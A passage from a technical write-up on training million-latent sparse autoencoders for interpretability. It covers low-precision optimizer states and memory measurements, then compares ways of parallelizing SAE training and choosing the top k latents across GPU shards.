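If the new errors have a systematic part that averages b, the accumulated error tends to b/(1 − β), which is 10b at β = 0.9 and 1,000b at β = 0.999. Random errors partly cancel, so their variance grows by a factor of 1/(1 − β²), or about 500 at β = 0.999, and their typical size grows only about 22-fold. Stochastic rounding removes the systematic error but leaves the random error. The group tracked one layer's second moment while training a 120-million-parameter language model, and the measured error under nearest rounding closely followed the prediction.

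Zhan and colleagues found that stochastic rounding, although unbiased, could also make training diverge or get worse at lower bit widths. Their method adds a random offset before rounding and subtracts the same offset when reading the number back. It regenerates the offset from a seed, so the offset doesn't need to be stored. In their tests, which didn't include SAEs, language models trained with 4-bit moments stayed close to those trained with full-precision moments.

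### The memory bill at a million latents

At 262,144 latents, 32-bit training still fits on the H100, so Goodfire could compare the recipes directly. Using bf16 weights and int8 moments cut peak memory from 49.57 to 22.46 GiB and the time per step from 0.179 to 0.127 seconds.

At 1,048,576 latents, only the smaller recipes fit. The SAE's 4.83 billion parameters take 4.5 GiB at one byte each.

| 1,048,576 latents, d = 2,304 | 32-bit throughout | bf16 weights, int8 moments |
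|---|---|---|
| Weights | 18.0 GiB | 9.0 GiB |
| Gradients | 18.0 GiB | 9.0 GiB |
| Two moments | 36.0 GiB | 9.1 GiB |
| One table of pre-activations for 4,096 tokens | 16.0 GiB | 8.0 GiB |
| **Total with one table** | **88.0 GiB** | **35.1 GiB** |
| Measured peak | does not fit | 45.5 GiB |

The H100 had 79.18 GiB available, so full precision does not fit even with a single table. In the other column, Goodfire measured the moments at 9.14 GiB. Two one-byte moments account for 9.00 GiB of that, and one 32-bit scale for every 256 numbers would account for the rest. The gradient figure assumes 16 bits each. The gap between 35.1 and 45.5 GiB would hold one more table and some smaller items.

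This recipe doesn't keep a 32-bit copy of the weights, which would add another 18 GiB. So the optimizer has to round the updated weights to bf16 at every step, which discards the rounding error.

Storing the optimizer moments in four bits could save at most another 4.4 GiB, but in practice it raised peak memory to 77.25 GiB, because the library's temporary 32-bit copies take up more memory than the four-bit format saves.

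The same account gives an estimate for the million-latent SAE on Gemma 2 9B, which needed 120 GB in 32-bit training, not counting tables. Storing the weights and gradients in bf16 and the moments in int8 reduces this to 42 GiB. If the tables and smaller items take as much memory as they did in Goodfire's runs, the total is about 61 GiB. That would fit on the H100 but leave less than 19 GiB, of which Gemma 2 9B's weights would take 17 GiB.

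### Recomputing the widest tables

Low precision alone would not have fit a million latents on one accelerator. An ordinary training step with bf16 weights and int8 moments used 44.63 GiB at 524,288 latents. Most of that memory holds tables with a column for every latent, so doubling the number of latents would take about 89 GiB.

Goodfire therefore discards most of these intermediate results and recomputes them during the backward pass. The code processes the million latents in 16 blocks of 65,536. For each block, it multiplies the batch by that part of the encoder again, computes the gradients for those latents, and frees the intermediate results before starting the next block. A 16-bit table for one block takes 0.5 GiB, compared with 8 GiB for all the latents. The training objective doesn't change, because the batch isn't split and BatchTopK still selects from all the latents at once.

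| bf16 weights, int8 moments | Ordinary step | With recomputation | Increase in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 524,288 latents | 44.63 GiB, 0.255 s | 22.93 GiB, 0.354 s | 1.39× |
| 786,432 latents | 66.80 GiB, 0.384 s | 34.23 GiB, 0.505 s | 1.31× |

Recomputation cuts peak memory by about half. Excluding the weights, gradients and moments, the ordinary step's peak is again large enough to hold almost eight full-width tables, and the recomputed step's peak could hold a little over two. So the recomputed step probably still stores some full-width results, perhaps because BatchTopK has to compare pre-activations across the whole dictionary.

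The added time is roughly what one would expect. An ordinary step has five large multiplications, two in the forward pass and three in the backward pass. Repeating the encoder's multiplication would add about 20% if multiplication took all the time, and handling the dictionary in pieces adds some overhead.

Recomputation also helps full-precision training, which reached 524,288 latents at a peak of 56.32 GiB. The fair comparison is therefore between half a million latents in 32 bits and a million in the smaller formats. Goodfire credits low precision with exactly doubling the number of latents. The gain would be a bit larger if widths didn't have to be powers of two. Scaling each peak up to 79.18 GiB gives about 740,000 latents in 32 bits and 1.8 million with int8 moments, with no room left for a language model.

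Training time becomes the next constraint. A training step with a million latents, int8 moments and stochastic rounding took 0.81 seconds for 4,096 tokens. At that rate, 500 million tokens would take 28 hours, and the 40 billion tokens of OpenAI's largest run would take about three months.

### The bug that hid the saving

When Goodfire first tried these eleven recipes, all ran out of memory at the same width, and none allowed a wider dictionary than full precision did. The cause was the mistake described earlier, in which small 32-bit vectors, such as biases and decoder norms, turned the large bf16 table into a 32-bit one.

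At 262,144 latents, a 32-bit vector with one number per latent takes 1 MiB. But combining it with a 16-bit table that has 4,096 times as many entries promotes the table to 32 bits, which doubles its size from 2 to 4 GiB. Every later table computed from that one is also 32-bit. The weights and moments did shrink, but the tables accounted for most of the peak memory use.

The fix kept the sensitive calculations in 32 bits and converted only their results. This doubled the widest dictionary the group could confirm, to 524,288 latents. A bug like this is easy to miss because it produces no error message and doesn't harm the SAE. The clue was that peak memory barely changed with the number format.

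### What the average benchmark missed

Goodfire measured quality in two main ways, and they gave very different answers about int8 moments.

The first was sparse probing, a standard benchmark for SAEs. It trains a simple classifier on one, two or five latents for each of 113 yes-or-no tasks. The score is the probability that the classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance. Int8 moments lowered the average score by 0.0027 on Gemma and 0.0015 on Qwen, less than the spread between full-precision runs with different seeds. Int4 moments lowered it by 0.0055 and 0.0082, both statistically significant. In a causal test on Gemma, which changed the model's behavior by editing the SAE's latents, int8 moments caused no detectable harm.

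But this benchmark is only weak evidence that lower-precision arithmetic does no harm. Two runs with identical settings differed by 0.0084, three times the drop measured with int8 on Gemma. The benchmark also can't detect the benefit of sixteen times as many latents, since scores among SAEs with int8 moments stayed between 0.775 and 0.792 from 32,768 latents to 524,288.

The other test used sequence-start tokens, which Goodfire had left out of training. Their activations are on average 14 times as long as ordinary ones in Gemma and 55 times as long in Qwen. The table gives each recipe's reconstruction error on Gemma's sequence-start tokens, relative to full precision at 32,768 latents. The last two columns are for a million latents.

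| Weights | Moments | Relative error | Seeds | Peak memory | Time per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 32-bit | 1.00 | 3 | does not fit | – |
| bf16, with a 32-bit copy | 32-bit | 0.99 | 1 | – | – |
| bf16 | bf16 | 1.22 | 1 | 54.4 GiB | 0.80 s |
| bf16 | int8, stochastic rounding | 2.10 | 3 | 45.5 GiB | 0.81 s |
| bf16 | int8 | 23.5 | 3 | 45.5 GiB | 0.80 s |
| bf16 | int4 | 24.4 | 3 | 77.3 GiB | 0.99 s |
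| bf16 | fp8 | 65.7 | 3 | 45.5 GiB | 0.76 s |

Recipes with fp8 multiplication and full-precision moments scored between 0.98 and 1.05, each from a single run. So low precision in the weights and multiplications was nearly harmless, and the damage came from the moments. The number of bits only partly explains this damage, since fp8 moments did much worse than int8 moments, although both use eight bits. That fits with the coarser spacing of fp8, which makes it even harder for the second moment, v, to decrease.

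Stochastic rounding removed most of the damage while adding about 1.6% to the time per step and using no extra memory. Goodfire's write-up places it in the optimizer but doesn't specify whether it applies to the moments, the bf16 weights or both. Either could help, because unbiased rounding lets v fall at the right average rate and preserves small weight updates that would otherwise disappear.

Whether the failure appears seems to depend on the size of the activation. Another group of held-out tokens had smaller activations than ordinary tokens, and on these every recipe's error stayed between 0.94 and 1.24 times the full-precision error. But size predicts little about how severe the failure is. Qwen's sequence-start activations are the largest of all, yet int8 raised the error on them only 5.6-fold.

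How much this matters depends on the use. Someone who skips the first token of every sequence, as Goodfire did in training, would avoid the worst of it, but someone looking for rare and extreme behavior might not. On ordinary tokens, int8 moments reduced explained variance from 0.815 to 0.806. This loss of 0.9 percentage points is small, but not negligible compared with the gain from adding latents. In the Llama experiments of Koriagin's group, the gain from each doubling of the number of latents had fallen to 1.7 points at 131 thousand latents. If it kept falling at the same rate, the doubling from half a million to a million would add about 0.8 points. Int8 moments may therefore lose about as much explained variance as that doubling adds, although the two figures come from different models and explained variance isn't the main reason to want rare latents.

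### Thresholds that stop moving

Goodfire also tried two other designs. One was Matryoshka BatchTopK, which trains several nested dictionaries at once. With this design, storing the optimizer moments in int8 raised the error on sequence-start tokens 43-fold, and stochastic rounding removed 99% of that increase.

JumpReLU failed in another way, because the effect of its sparsity penalty changed unpredictably with numerical precision. With the same data and the same penalty, the full-precision SAE had 17 active latents per token, the int8 one had 70, and the one with int8 and stochastic rounding had 86. The target was 100, so the full-precision run missed by the most. But a researcher who tuned the penalty at one precision would get a different sparsity at another, wouldn't see the change in the training loss, and couldn't fairly compare the resulting SAEs.

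The problem came from storing the thresholds' moments in int8. A threshold moved 1.04 times the learning rate per step with full-precision moments, but only 0.078 times with int8 moments. It therefore rose about 13 times too slowly, and too many latents stayed active. A block of thresholds covers many latents, some common and some rare, so a small v can get stuck when it shares a block with a large one.

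The remedy is to keep the thresholds' moments in full precision, which takes only 8 MiB for a million thresholds. In a shorter run, doing this for only the thresholds reduced the number of active latents from 331 to 27, close to the 20 obtained with full precision. That experiment used a single seed, and Goodfire treats its explanation as provisional.

Goodfire recommends bf16 weights, int8 moments with stochastic rounding, and full-precision moments for any learned thresholds. Its evidence comes from one layer in each of two small models, and it compared this setup with full precision almost entirely at 32,768 latents. It also measured quality in wider int8 SAEs, up to 524,288 latents, but without full-precision counterparts. In those SAEs, the error on sequence-start tokens was 8 to 5,508 times the error on ordinary tokens, and this ratio tended to grow with both width and training time.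 The ratio also rises with width in full precision, from 2.8 at 32,768 latents to 17 at 131,072, so it is unknown how much of the increase is due to int8.

There is no quality measurement at a million latents. The demonstration ran with Gemma 2 2B on the same GPU and peaked at 56.50 GiB of memory. It lasted 200 steps, or about 819,000 tokens, which is less than a tenth of the 10 million tokens that OpenAI and Anthropic wait before counting a latent as dead.

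### Optimizers in other SAE software

The documentation of the main open SAE trainers does not yet list 8-bit moments as a standard option. SAELens, which Goodfire combined with torchao, uses Adam, according to Decode Research's *Training Sparse Autoencoders*. It can run computations in 16 bits for speed, but according to the guide, SAEs often train poorly when the whole SAE is set to bf16, and the developers don't know why. Goodfire's results suggest that one possible reason is that this setting may reduce the precision of biases, decoder norms and a few other calculations that Goodfire's bf16 recipes kept in 32 bits.

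OpenMOSS's *Training*, the reference for the Llamascopium library, lists Adam and SparseAdam as optimizers, along with gradient accumulation and a separate learning-rate factor for JumpReLU thresholds. That factor could partly compensate for thresholds that move too slowly, though it wasn't designed for this. EleutherAI's *Sparsify transformers with SAEs and transcoders* includes a "load_in_8bit" setting, but it applies only to the language model and doesn't affect the SAE's optimizer moments.

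Some researchers have replaced Adam with optimizers that keep fewer moments. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (2025) used Signum, which moves each weight by a fixed amount in the direction set by its average gradient and needs no second moment. The switch was meant to improve quality, because SAEs whose latents could only be on or off used almost none of their dictionary when trained with Adam. The paper used a schedule-free version of Signum that also averages the weights, so the memory saving depends on the implementation. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) used Dion, another momentum-based optimizer, for transcoders with up to 262,144 latents.

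Neither paper compares memory use with Adam's. For a million latents on Gemma 2 2B, a single moment in bf16 takes 9.0 GiB, about the same as Adam's two moments in int8. An optimizer that stores only one moment could therefore save about as much memory as Goodfire's recipe without going below 16 bits, provided it trains equally good SAEs.

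## Copying the dictionary or splitting its latents

A single H100 reached a million latents only on a small language model and with compressed moments. Several accelerators can train a wider dictionary or keep the moments in full precision, depending on what each one holds. In data parallelism, each accelerator holds the whole dictionary and processes part of the batch. In tensor parallelism over latents, each holds some of the latents and processes every token. Both methods divide the arithmetic evenly, but they differ in how much memory each accelerator needs and how much data moves between accelerators.

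### Copies that share their gradients

Suppose r accelerators each hold a full copy of the SAE. Each runs the forward and backward passes on B/r of the tokens and computes gradients for both matrices from those tokens alone. An all-reduce then combines these gradients, which total 2·n·d numbers on each accelerator. Every accelerator applies the same Adam update, so the copies stay identical.

For the million-latent SAE on Gemma 2 9B, the all-reduce covers 7.5 billion numbers, or 30 GB in 32-bit precision. This amount is the same for any batch size, so data parallelism needs less communication per token with larger batches.

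Data parallelism doesn't reduce the dictionary's memory use per accelerator. Each one needs 120 GB for weights, gradients and moments, so eight 80 GB GPUs with full copies still can't train this SAE. Each accelerator also repeats the entire Adam update, with its 210 GB of memory traffic.

Training software usually overlaps some of the gradient exchange with computation by sending one layer's gradients while the accelerator computes the next layer's. An SAE has only two large gradients, so the first can be sent while the accelerator computes the second, but no computation is left to overlap with sending the second. Gao and colleagues overlapped the exchange of encoder gradients with other work and describe the improvement as small.

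### Shards that share their reconstruction

Shoeybi, Patwary and colleagues (2019), in *Megatron-LM*, showed how to split the feed-forward block of a transformer across GPUs with very little communication. An SAE has the same two-matrix shape, so the method carries over directly. With p accelerators, each holding n/p latents, the forward pass has four steps:

1. Every accelerator receives the whole batch X, a table of B by d numbers.
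2. Accelerator i multiplies X by its own encoder rows and applies the activation rule, which gives a sparse table Zᵢ with B rows and n/p columns. JumpReLU needs no communication here because each threshold is stored with its latent, while TopK needs an extra exchange to rank latents on different accelerators.
3. It multiplies Zᵢ by its own decoder columns to get a partial reconstruction, which has B rows and the full d columns.
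4. An all-reduce adds up the p partial reconstructions, and every accelerator adds the shared bias to the total.

In symbols, the last two steps compute

$$\hat{X} = b_{\text{pre}} + \sum_{i=1}^{p} Z_i \,\big(W_{\text{dec}}^{(i)}\big)^{\top}$$

The table of pre-activations, by far the widest in the calculation, never leaves the accelerators that compute it.

This works because the split keeps all of a latent's weights on one accelerator. The alternative is to divide the d input coordinates, so that each accelerator computes part of every pre-activation. In the toy SAE from the first section, latent 7 has direction (0, 0.6, 0.8, 0) and a threshold of 1.0. An accelerator with the first two coordinates of x would get 0.54, and one with the last two would get 0.96. Both are below the threshold, although the true pre-activation is 1.5. The accelerators would therefore have to add their partial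 pre-activations, n numbers per token, before applying the activation rule. Shoeybi's group rejected this kind of split for transformers for the same reason.

Lippe points out in *Part 4.1* of a tutorial on training large models that if each of four accelerators adds its own copy of the shared output bias before the sum, the total contains four biases. The bias then learns four times as fast as intended. Adding it once, after the all-reduce, avoids the problem.

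### A backward pass with no second large exchange

After the all-reduce, every accelerator has the full reconstruction and the original batch, so each can compute E, the gradient of the loss with respect to the reconstruction. With Mᵢ marking which of its latents were active, the gradients for accelerator i's weights are

$$G_{\text{dec}}^{(i)} = E^{\top} Z_i, \qquad G_{\text{enc}}^{(i)} = \big((E\,W_{\text{dec}}^{(i)}) \odot M_i\big)^{\top} X$$

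That accelerator already holds every term on the right-hand side, so it computes these gradients and updates its own Adam moments and weights without sending the results to any other accelerator.

In the toy SAE with k = 2, accelerator A holds latents 1 to 4 and accelerator B holds latents 5 to 8. The input is (2.0, 0.9, 1.2, 0.2) and the reconstruction is (2.0, 0.9, 1.2, 0), so the gradient of the squared error is E = (0, 0, 0, −0.4). A multiplies E by the activation of latent 2, which is 2.0, and gets a decoder gradient of (0, 0, 0, −0.8). B does the same for latent 7, whose activation is 1.5, and gets (0, 0, 0, −0.6). Both updates will tilt the latents' directions toward the fourth coordinate, which is missing from the reconstruction.

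A transformer needs a second all-reduce at this point. Its block has to pass a gradient back to the layer before it, and that gradient is a sum over all hidden units:

$$G_X = \sum_{i=1}^{p} \big((E\,W_{\text{dec}}^{(i)}) \odot M_i\big)\, W_{\text{enc}}^{(i)}$$

Each accelerator can compute only its own term of G_X, so the terms have to be added in another B by d exchange. SAE training doesn't need G_X, because the SAE's input comes from a language model whose weights stay fixed. The training code can therefore skip both the multiplication and the exchange. The exchange would be needed if someone trained SAEs at several layers together through the language model, because the error at a later SAE would then depend on an earlier one.

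A few smaller exchanges remain. The table gives their sizes for the Gemma SAE with 4,096 tokens per batch.

| What the accelerators add up | Numbers per step | When it is needed |
|---|---|---|
| Partial reconstructions | Bd = 14.7 million | always |
| Gradient of the shared bias | d = 3,584 | if the encoder subtracts the bias |
| Count of active latents per token | B = 4,096 | if the penalty depends on a target count |
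| Sum of squared gradients | 1 | if the code clips gradients |

The encoder subtracts the shared bias from the input. Because the bias is the same for every token, its gradient needs the sum of G_X over the batch but not G_X itself. To get this sum, Gao and colleagues first sum the pre-activation gradients over the batch, which leaves one number per latent, and then multiply by the encoder weights. When the latents are split, each accelerator does this for its own latents and contributes d numbers to an all-reduce. For gradient clipping, each accelerator sums the squares of its own gradients and shares that one number.

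A plain JumpReLU penalty adds a fixed amount per active latent, so each accelerator can compute the penalty for its own latents. Some versions also need the token's total count of active latents, which no accelerator can compute from its own latents alone. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, a ByteDance study by Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), the penalty's strength depends on how far that total is from a target.

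To revive dead latents, OpenAI's recipe trains some of them to reconstruct the error left by the live ones. When latents are split, this second reconstruction requires another B by d sum across accelerators, which doubles the data in the main exchange.

### The ratio 2n/B

Data parallelism all-reduces 2nd gradients per step, and tensor parallelism all-reduces Bd numbers. The width of the activation vector cancels out:

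$$\frac{2nd}{Bd} = \frac{2n}{B}$$

| Latents n | Tokens per batch B | Ratio 2n/B |
|---|---|---|
| 131,072 | 4,096 | 64 |
| 1,048,576 | 4,096 | 512 |
| 16,777,216 | 131,072 | 256 |

The third row uses the size of OpenAI's largest dictionary and the batch size of most of OpenAI's experiments. That batch is 32 times as large as Gemma Scope's, but splitting the latents still exchanges only 1/256 as much data as copying the dictionary. With a million latents, the two methods would exchange equal amounts only if the batch had about two million tokens.

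In a language model of Gemma's width, a feed-forward block with a hidden layer four times as wide as its input would have 14,336 hidden units. Shoeybi's group trained its GPT-2 models on batches of 512 sequences of 1,024 tokens, or 524,288 tokens. At that batch size the ratio is 0.055, so the block's gradients are one-eighteenth the size of a single exchange of its outputs. In SAEs the gradients are larger than the outputs because SAEs have far more hidden units and usually train on smaller batches.

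Lieberum and colleagues also chose to split the latents in most cases. They describe the all-reduce of full gradients as requiring heavy communication and Megatron's split as requiring minimal communication, and they used as much tensor parallelism as possible for every width except the smallest, 16 thousand latents. For those small SAEs, the time to copy activations from the host computer to the accelerators mattered more.

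Draye and colleagues compared the two methods for cross-layer transcoders, which are even larger than sparse autoencoders because they have many decoders. Splitting the latents used much less memory per GPU and ran faster than copying the dictionary. Their largest example has 65,536 latents at each of 16 layers of Llama-3.2 1B. By their formula, it has about 18 billion parameters, which would take 292 GB at 16 bytes each, or 37 GB per GPU when split across eight. They trained it on one server with eight H100s in about 17 hours.

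A 512-fold difference in data doesn't imply a 512-fold difference in time. The ratio leaves out the numbers that TopK exchanges to rank latents and OpenAI's second reconstruction. It is also calculated for dense gradients. By the earlier estimate for 64 active latents per token, at most 22% of the Gemma SAE's latents would be active in a batch. If the copies sent gradients only for those latents, the ratio would fall from 512 to about 113, although the accelerators would first have to agree on which latents to include.

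An accelerator can send some gradients while it computes others, but the backward pass can't begin until the reconstruction exchange has produced its total. Zhao, Gu and colleagues (2023) explain in *PyTorch FSDP* that such an exchange is hard to overlap with computation unless the software has unrelated work to run in the meantime. A second microbatch could provide that work. Every exchange also has a fixed start-up time, which is a larger share of the time needed to send a 59 MB table than of the time needed to send 30 GB of gradients.

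The comparison also leaves out two advantages of splitting. With eight shards, each accelerator updates an eighth of the weights, so its memory traffic for Adam falls from 210 GB to 26 GB per step. Each weight it reads is also used for all 4,096 tokens instead of 512, which keeps the arithmetic units busier.

### Splitting the decoder along the other axis

The decoder can also be split by output coordinate while the encoder stays split by latent. Each accelerator then holds d/p rows of the decoder, which give d/p coordinates of the reconstruction for all n latents. The memory per accelerator is the same as when both are split by latent.

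The accelerators first gather each token's active latents as k indices and k values. Each accelerator can then compute its own coordinates of the reconstruction in full, so there are no partial reconstructions to add. In the backward pass, each accelerator has only its own coordinates of the error, so the gradient for each active latent must be summed across accelerators, which means communicating about k more numbers per token. For k = 64, the total is about 192 numbers per token, compared with 3,584 for a full reconstruction at Gemma's width.

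This layout appears in *The Circuits Research Landscape* (2025), a joint report on circuit tracing. In its section on training transcoders, Shabalin, Piotrowski and colleagues call splitting by latent the standard approach but warn that slow links between servers can severely degrade training once a transcoder outgrows one server's eight GPUs. In one benchmark, on four NVIDIA A40 GPUs with 524,288 latents and k = 64, the combined forward and backward pass ran at 47.8% of the maximum possible arithmetic speed when the decoder was split by coordinate and 40% when it was split by latent.

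Zhuo and colleagues measured a larger gain on 128 GPUs, with a cross-layer transcoder for the 36-layer Qwen3-8B.

| Decoder | Computation | Communication | Whole step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split by latent, dense | 0.800 s | 0.224 s | 1.025 s |
| Split by coordinate, dense | 0.451 s | 0.101 s | 0.552 s |
| Split by coordinate, sparse lookup | 0.281 s | 0.074 s | 0.355 s |

Even for the cross-layer transcoder, communication was only 22% of the original step, and most of the improvement came from faster computation. An SAE should gain less, because it has only one reconstruction to sum per token, while the transcoder had 36, one for each layer. The coordinate split also makes some simple operations harder. OpenAI and DeepMind rescale every decoder column to unit length after each update, but an accelerator that holds only part of each column can't compute the column's length alone.

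If the activations aren't stored in sparse form, the coordinate split loses its advantage, because the accelerators would have to gather all n latents for every token. The report recommends the latent split in that case.

### Shards and copies in one grid

The two methods can be combined. The *Distributed Guidelines* in the documentation for OpenMOSS's SAE library give an example with eight GPUs in a grid of two rows and four columns. GPUs 0 to 3 process the first half of the batch, and each holds a quarter of the dictionary. GPUs 4 to 7 hold the same four quarters and process the second half of the batch.

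In general, let p be the number of shards and r the number of copies, which takes pr accelerators. Each accelerator holds n/p latents and processes B/r tokens. If the weights, gradients and moments take 16 bytes per parameter and the code stores c tables of pre-activations in 32-bit precision, the memory per accelerator in bytes is

$$\frac{32\,nd}{p} + \frac{4c\,Bn}{pr}$$

The first term depends only on the number of shards. An averaged copy of the weights would add to this term and would also shrink as 1/p. The second term depends only on the total number of accelerators, because halving the tokens shrinks a table as much as halving the latents does.

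The grid needs two kinds of exchange. The p shards of each copy add up their partial reconstructions for B/r tokens, and the r accelerators that hold the same shard add up their 2nd/p gradients. On a ring of m devices, an all-reduce makes each device send 2(m − 1)/m times the size of the array. Adding the two exchanges gives the numbers that each accelerator sends per step:

$$\frac{2d}{pr}\,\big[\,2n(r-1) + B(p-1)\,\big]$$

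Each extra copy adds 2n inside the brackets, and each extra shard adds B. The following grids are possible for the Gemma SAE on eight accelerators, with 4,096 tokens, 32-bit precision and the eight tables estimated from Goodfire's measurements.

| Shards × copies | Weights, gradients and moments | Eight tables | Data sent per accelerator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 8 | 120 GB | 17 GB | 52.6 GB |
| 2 × 4 | 60 GB | 17 GB | 22.6 GB |
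| 4 × 2 | 30 GB | 17 GB | 7.6 GB |
| 8 × 1 | 15 GB | 17 GB | 0.1 GB |

Assuming links that carry 100 GB per second, communication would take about half a second per step on the first grid and about a millisecond on the last. Eight Hopper GPUs at peak speed could finish the multiplications in roughly 0.02 seconds. At this batch size, the GPUs in a grid with even two copies would therefore spend most of each step waiting for communication, unless its links were much faster.

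By this count, the grid with only shards sends the least data until the number of accelerators exceeds 4n/B, which is 1,024 for this SAE. But *TorchTitan* (2024), which describes a PyTorch system for training language models, notes that engineers usually keep tensor parallelism within one server and limit it to eight GPUs, because the computation has to wait for its data exchanges. When Rajbhandari and colleagues split a 40-billion-parameter language model across two servers with Megatron's tensor parallelism, it ran at less than 5% of the hardware's peak speed.

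That limit of eight comes from models that need many more exchanges than an SAE. Shoeybi's method needs four all-reduces per transformer layer, two in the forward pass and two in the backward pass, or 168 per step for a model with 42 layers. An SAE needs one large all-reduce. OpenAI split its largest SAE 512 ways, far beyond a single server, which suggests that the limit doesn't apply to SAEs. However, Gao's group says large batches were very important for reducing the overhead of parallel training. Overhead that doesn't grow with the batch would explain this.

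Copying the dictionary is still useful because it lets each accelerator receive only part of the batch and leaves fewer accelerators in each ring waiting for each other. Once a shard fits comfortably in memory, adding copies is also the simplest way to use more accelerators.

### Dividing the memory of the copies

Data parallelism stores a copy of the weights and moments on every accelerator. ZeRO (Rajbhandari et al.) removes this duplication in three stages, while each accelerator still processes its own tokens.

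In the first stage, each accelerator stores the Adam moments for only its share of the parameters, updates those parameters, and sends the new weights to the others. The second stage also divides the gradients, so each accelerator receives only the summed gradients it needs for its own update. The third stage also divides the weights, which the accelerators must gather whenever a calculation needs them.

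For the Gemma SAE on eight accelerators in 32-bit precision, the memory before any tables is as follows.

| What the accelerators divide | Bytes per parameter | Memory each | Data exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (plain copies) | 16 | 120 GB | 1× |
| Moments | 4 + 4 + 8/8 = 9 | 68 GB | 1× |
| Moments and gradients | 4 + 12/8 = 5.5 | 41 GB | 1× |
| Moments, gradients and weights | 16/8 = 2 | 15 GB, plus gathered weights | 1.5× |

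The first two stages of ZeRO add no communication, because an all-reduce already consists of two halves. The first half sums the gradients and leaves each accelerator with a share of the totals, and the second distributes the totals to every accelerator. ZeRO updates the weights between the two halves and distributes the new weights instead of the gradients. The third stage distributes the weights twice, once for the forward pass and once for the backward pass, so it requires 1.5 times as much communication.

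Only the third stage depends on how many layers a model has. The first two would work for an SAE without any change to its structure. The 41 GB figure assumes that the code computes the gradients in pieces. If the code computes a whole matrix's gradient before sending any of it, that gradient briefly takes another 15 GB.

ZeRO can also remove the duplication within a grid. In the 4 × 2 grid above, each accelerator's 30 GB includes 15 GB of moments that another accelerator also stores. Dividing these moments between the two copies would save 7.5 GB per accelerator. Dividing the weights and gradients as well would reduce the memory for all three to 1/(pr) of the total, apart from temporarily gathered weights. Rajbhandari's group proposed the same combination for language models.

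### Whether an SAE has too few layers

Fully sharded data parallelism (FSDP) is PyTorch's version of ZeRO's third stage. According to the Ohio Supercomputer Center's *HOWTO*, the current form is FSDP2, and the original is deprecated as of PyTorch 2.11. In the original design, as Zhao's group describes it, the software divides a model into units, typically one or more layers each, and spreads every unit's weights across all the accelerators. Each accelerator gathers a unit's full weights just before running it, then frees the parts assigned to other accelerators. While one unit runs, the software gathers the weights for the next.

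Gao and colleagues write that pipeline parallelism and FSDP are both "inapplicable" to SAEs because SAEs have very few layers. They give no measurements for either method, so the claim rests on how each one works.

OpenAI's statement is right about pipeline parallelism, which assigns consecutive layers to different accelerators and passes microbatches from one to the next. An SAE has only two stages, the encoder and the decoder, so the method can't use a third accelerator. With TopK, traffic between the two accelerators would be small, because they would need to send only each token's active latents. But the stages are badly matched, because sparse kernels make the decoder's work tiny while the encoder still computes every pre-activation. Even if the stages were balanced, each accelerator would sit idle while the pipeline fills and empties.

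The first of FSDP's two problems is memory, because the peak includes the largest unit at full size. If each of the Gemma SAE's matrices is one unit, an accelerator in a group of eight holds 15 GB of its own state, 15 GB of gathered weights and up to 15 GB of gradients for the same matrix. The total of up to 45 GB fits on an 80 GB accelerator, so FSDP is possible for this SAE. With 16.8 million latents at Gemma's width, each matrix would have 60 billion weights and take 120 GB even in 16-bit precision. An 80 GB accelerator could not hold a gathered matrix of that size, however many accelerators shared the storage.

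The second problem is that gathering the weights is hard to overlap with computation. The encoder runs first, so the accelerators are idle until its weights arrive. They could gather the decoder while the encoder runs, but both matrices would then be in memory at once, taking up as much space as an ordinary copy.

Both problems come from treating a whole matrix as the smallest unit. The matrix can be split because latents are independent until the activation rule or the final sum. Suppose the code divides the million latents into 16 blocks of 65,536, as Goodfire did to save memory on one GPU. It gathers the encoder rows of the first block, then gathers those of the second while computing the first block's pre-activations. For JumpReLU, it can decode each block immediately and add the result to a running reconstruction. For TopK, it must encode every block before selecting the largest pre-activations,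 so it processes the decoder blocks in a second round. Only two blocks need to be in memory at any time.

Each block of encoder rows would contain 235 million weights, or 0.9 GB. Zhao et al. split a transfer of about a billion 32-bit numbers into all-gathers of different sizes. The total time began to rise rapidly once each all-gather carried fewer than 33 million numbers, or about 9,200 latents at Gemma's width, which is well below the 65,536 latents in each block here. Gathering in blocks would therefore solve the memory problem and allow communication to overlap with computation.

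FSDP exchanges 1.5 times as much data in total as plain data parallelism, and 768 times as much as the latent split for a million latents and 4,096 tokens. An SAE could skip the second gather of the encoder's weights, because they aren't needed to compute the gradients of either matrix. That would reduce the 768 to 640.

Overlap can hide this traffic only if each accelerator has enough tokens. A Hopper GPU needs about 250 tokens to stay busy when it reads 16-bit weights from its own memory. If the links between GPUs are ten times slower than that memory, it needs about 2,500 tokens in the forward pass. Gemma Scope's batch, split across eight accelerators, would give each one 512 tokens, and OpenAI's, split across 512 accelerators, would give each one 256.

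OpenAI's conclusion about FSDP is therefore better supported than the reason it gives. One could write a block-wise version of FSDP for a two-layer SAE, and it would fit in memory. But it would move billions of weights to the tokens at every step, whereas splitting the latents requires moving only one vector of width d per token.

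## Choosing the top k latents across shards

The accelerators must identify the active latents before summing their partial reconstructions. TopK keeps the k largest of a token's n pre-activations, but each of the p shards computes only n/p of them, so a shard can't tell from its own values which are in the top k. Each accelerator could rank all the pre-activations if it received them from the other shards, but in a wide dictionary this would mean sending far more data than sending the partial reconstructions.

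### An exact ranking from k candidates per shard

Each shard needs to send only its k largest pre-activations:

1. For every token, each accelerator finds the k largest pre-activations among its own latents.
2. An all-gather gives every accelerator the values and indices of all pk candidates.
3. Every accelerator picks the k largest candidates, breaking ties by index so that all of them pick the same ones.
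4. Each accelerator sets its other latents to zero and decodes the winners it holds.

This gives exactly the same result as ranking all n latents together. If a latent is among the k largest in the dictionary, at most k − 1 latents rank above it, so at most k − 1 rank above it on its own shard, and it becomes one of that shard's k candidates. Since all of the k largest latents are candidates, they are also the k largest candidates.

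In the toy SAE with k = 2, accelerator A sends latents 2 and 4, with values 2.0 and 0.9, and accelerator B sends latents 7 and 8, with values 1.5 and 0.88. Latents 2 and 7 are selected, as they were when the accelerators exchanged all eight values. The backward pass needs no second ranking, because each accelerator already has the indices of its selected latents.

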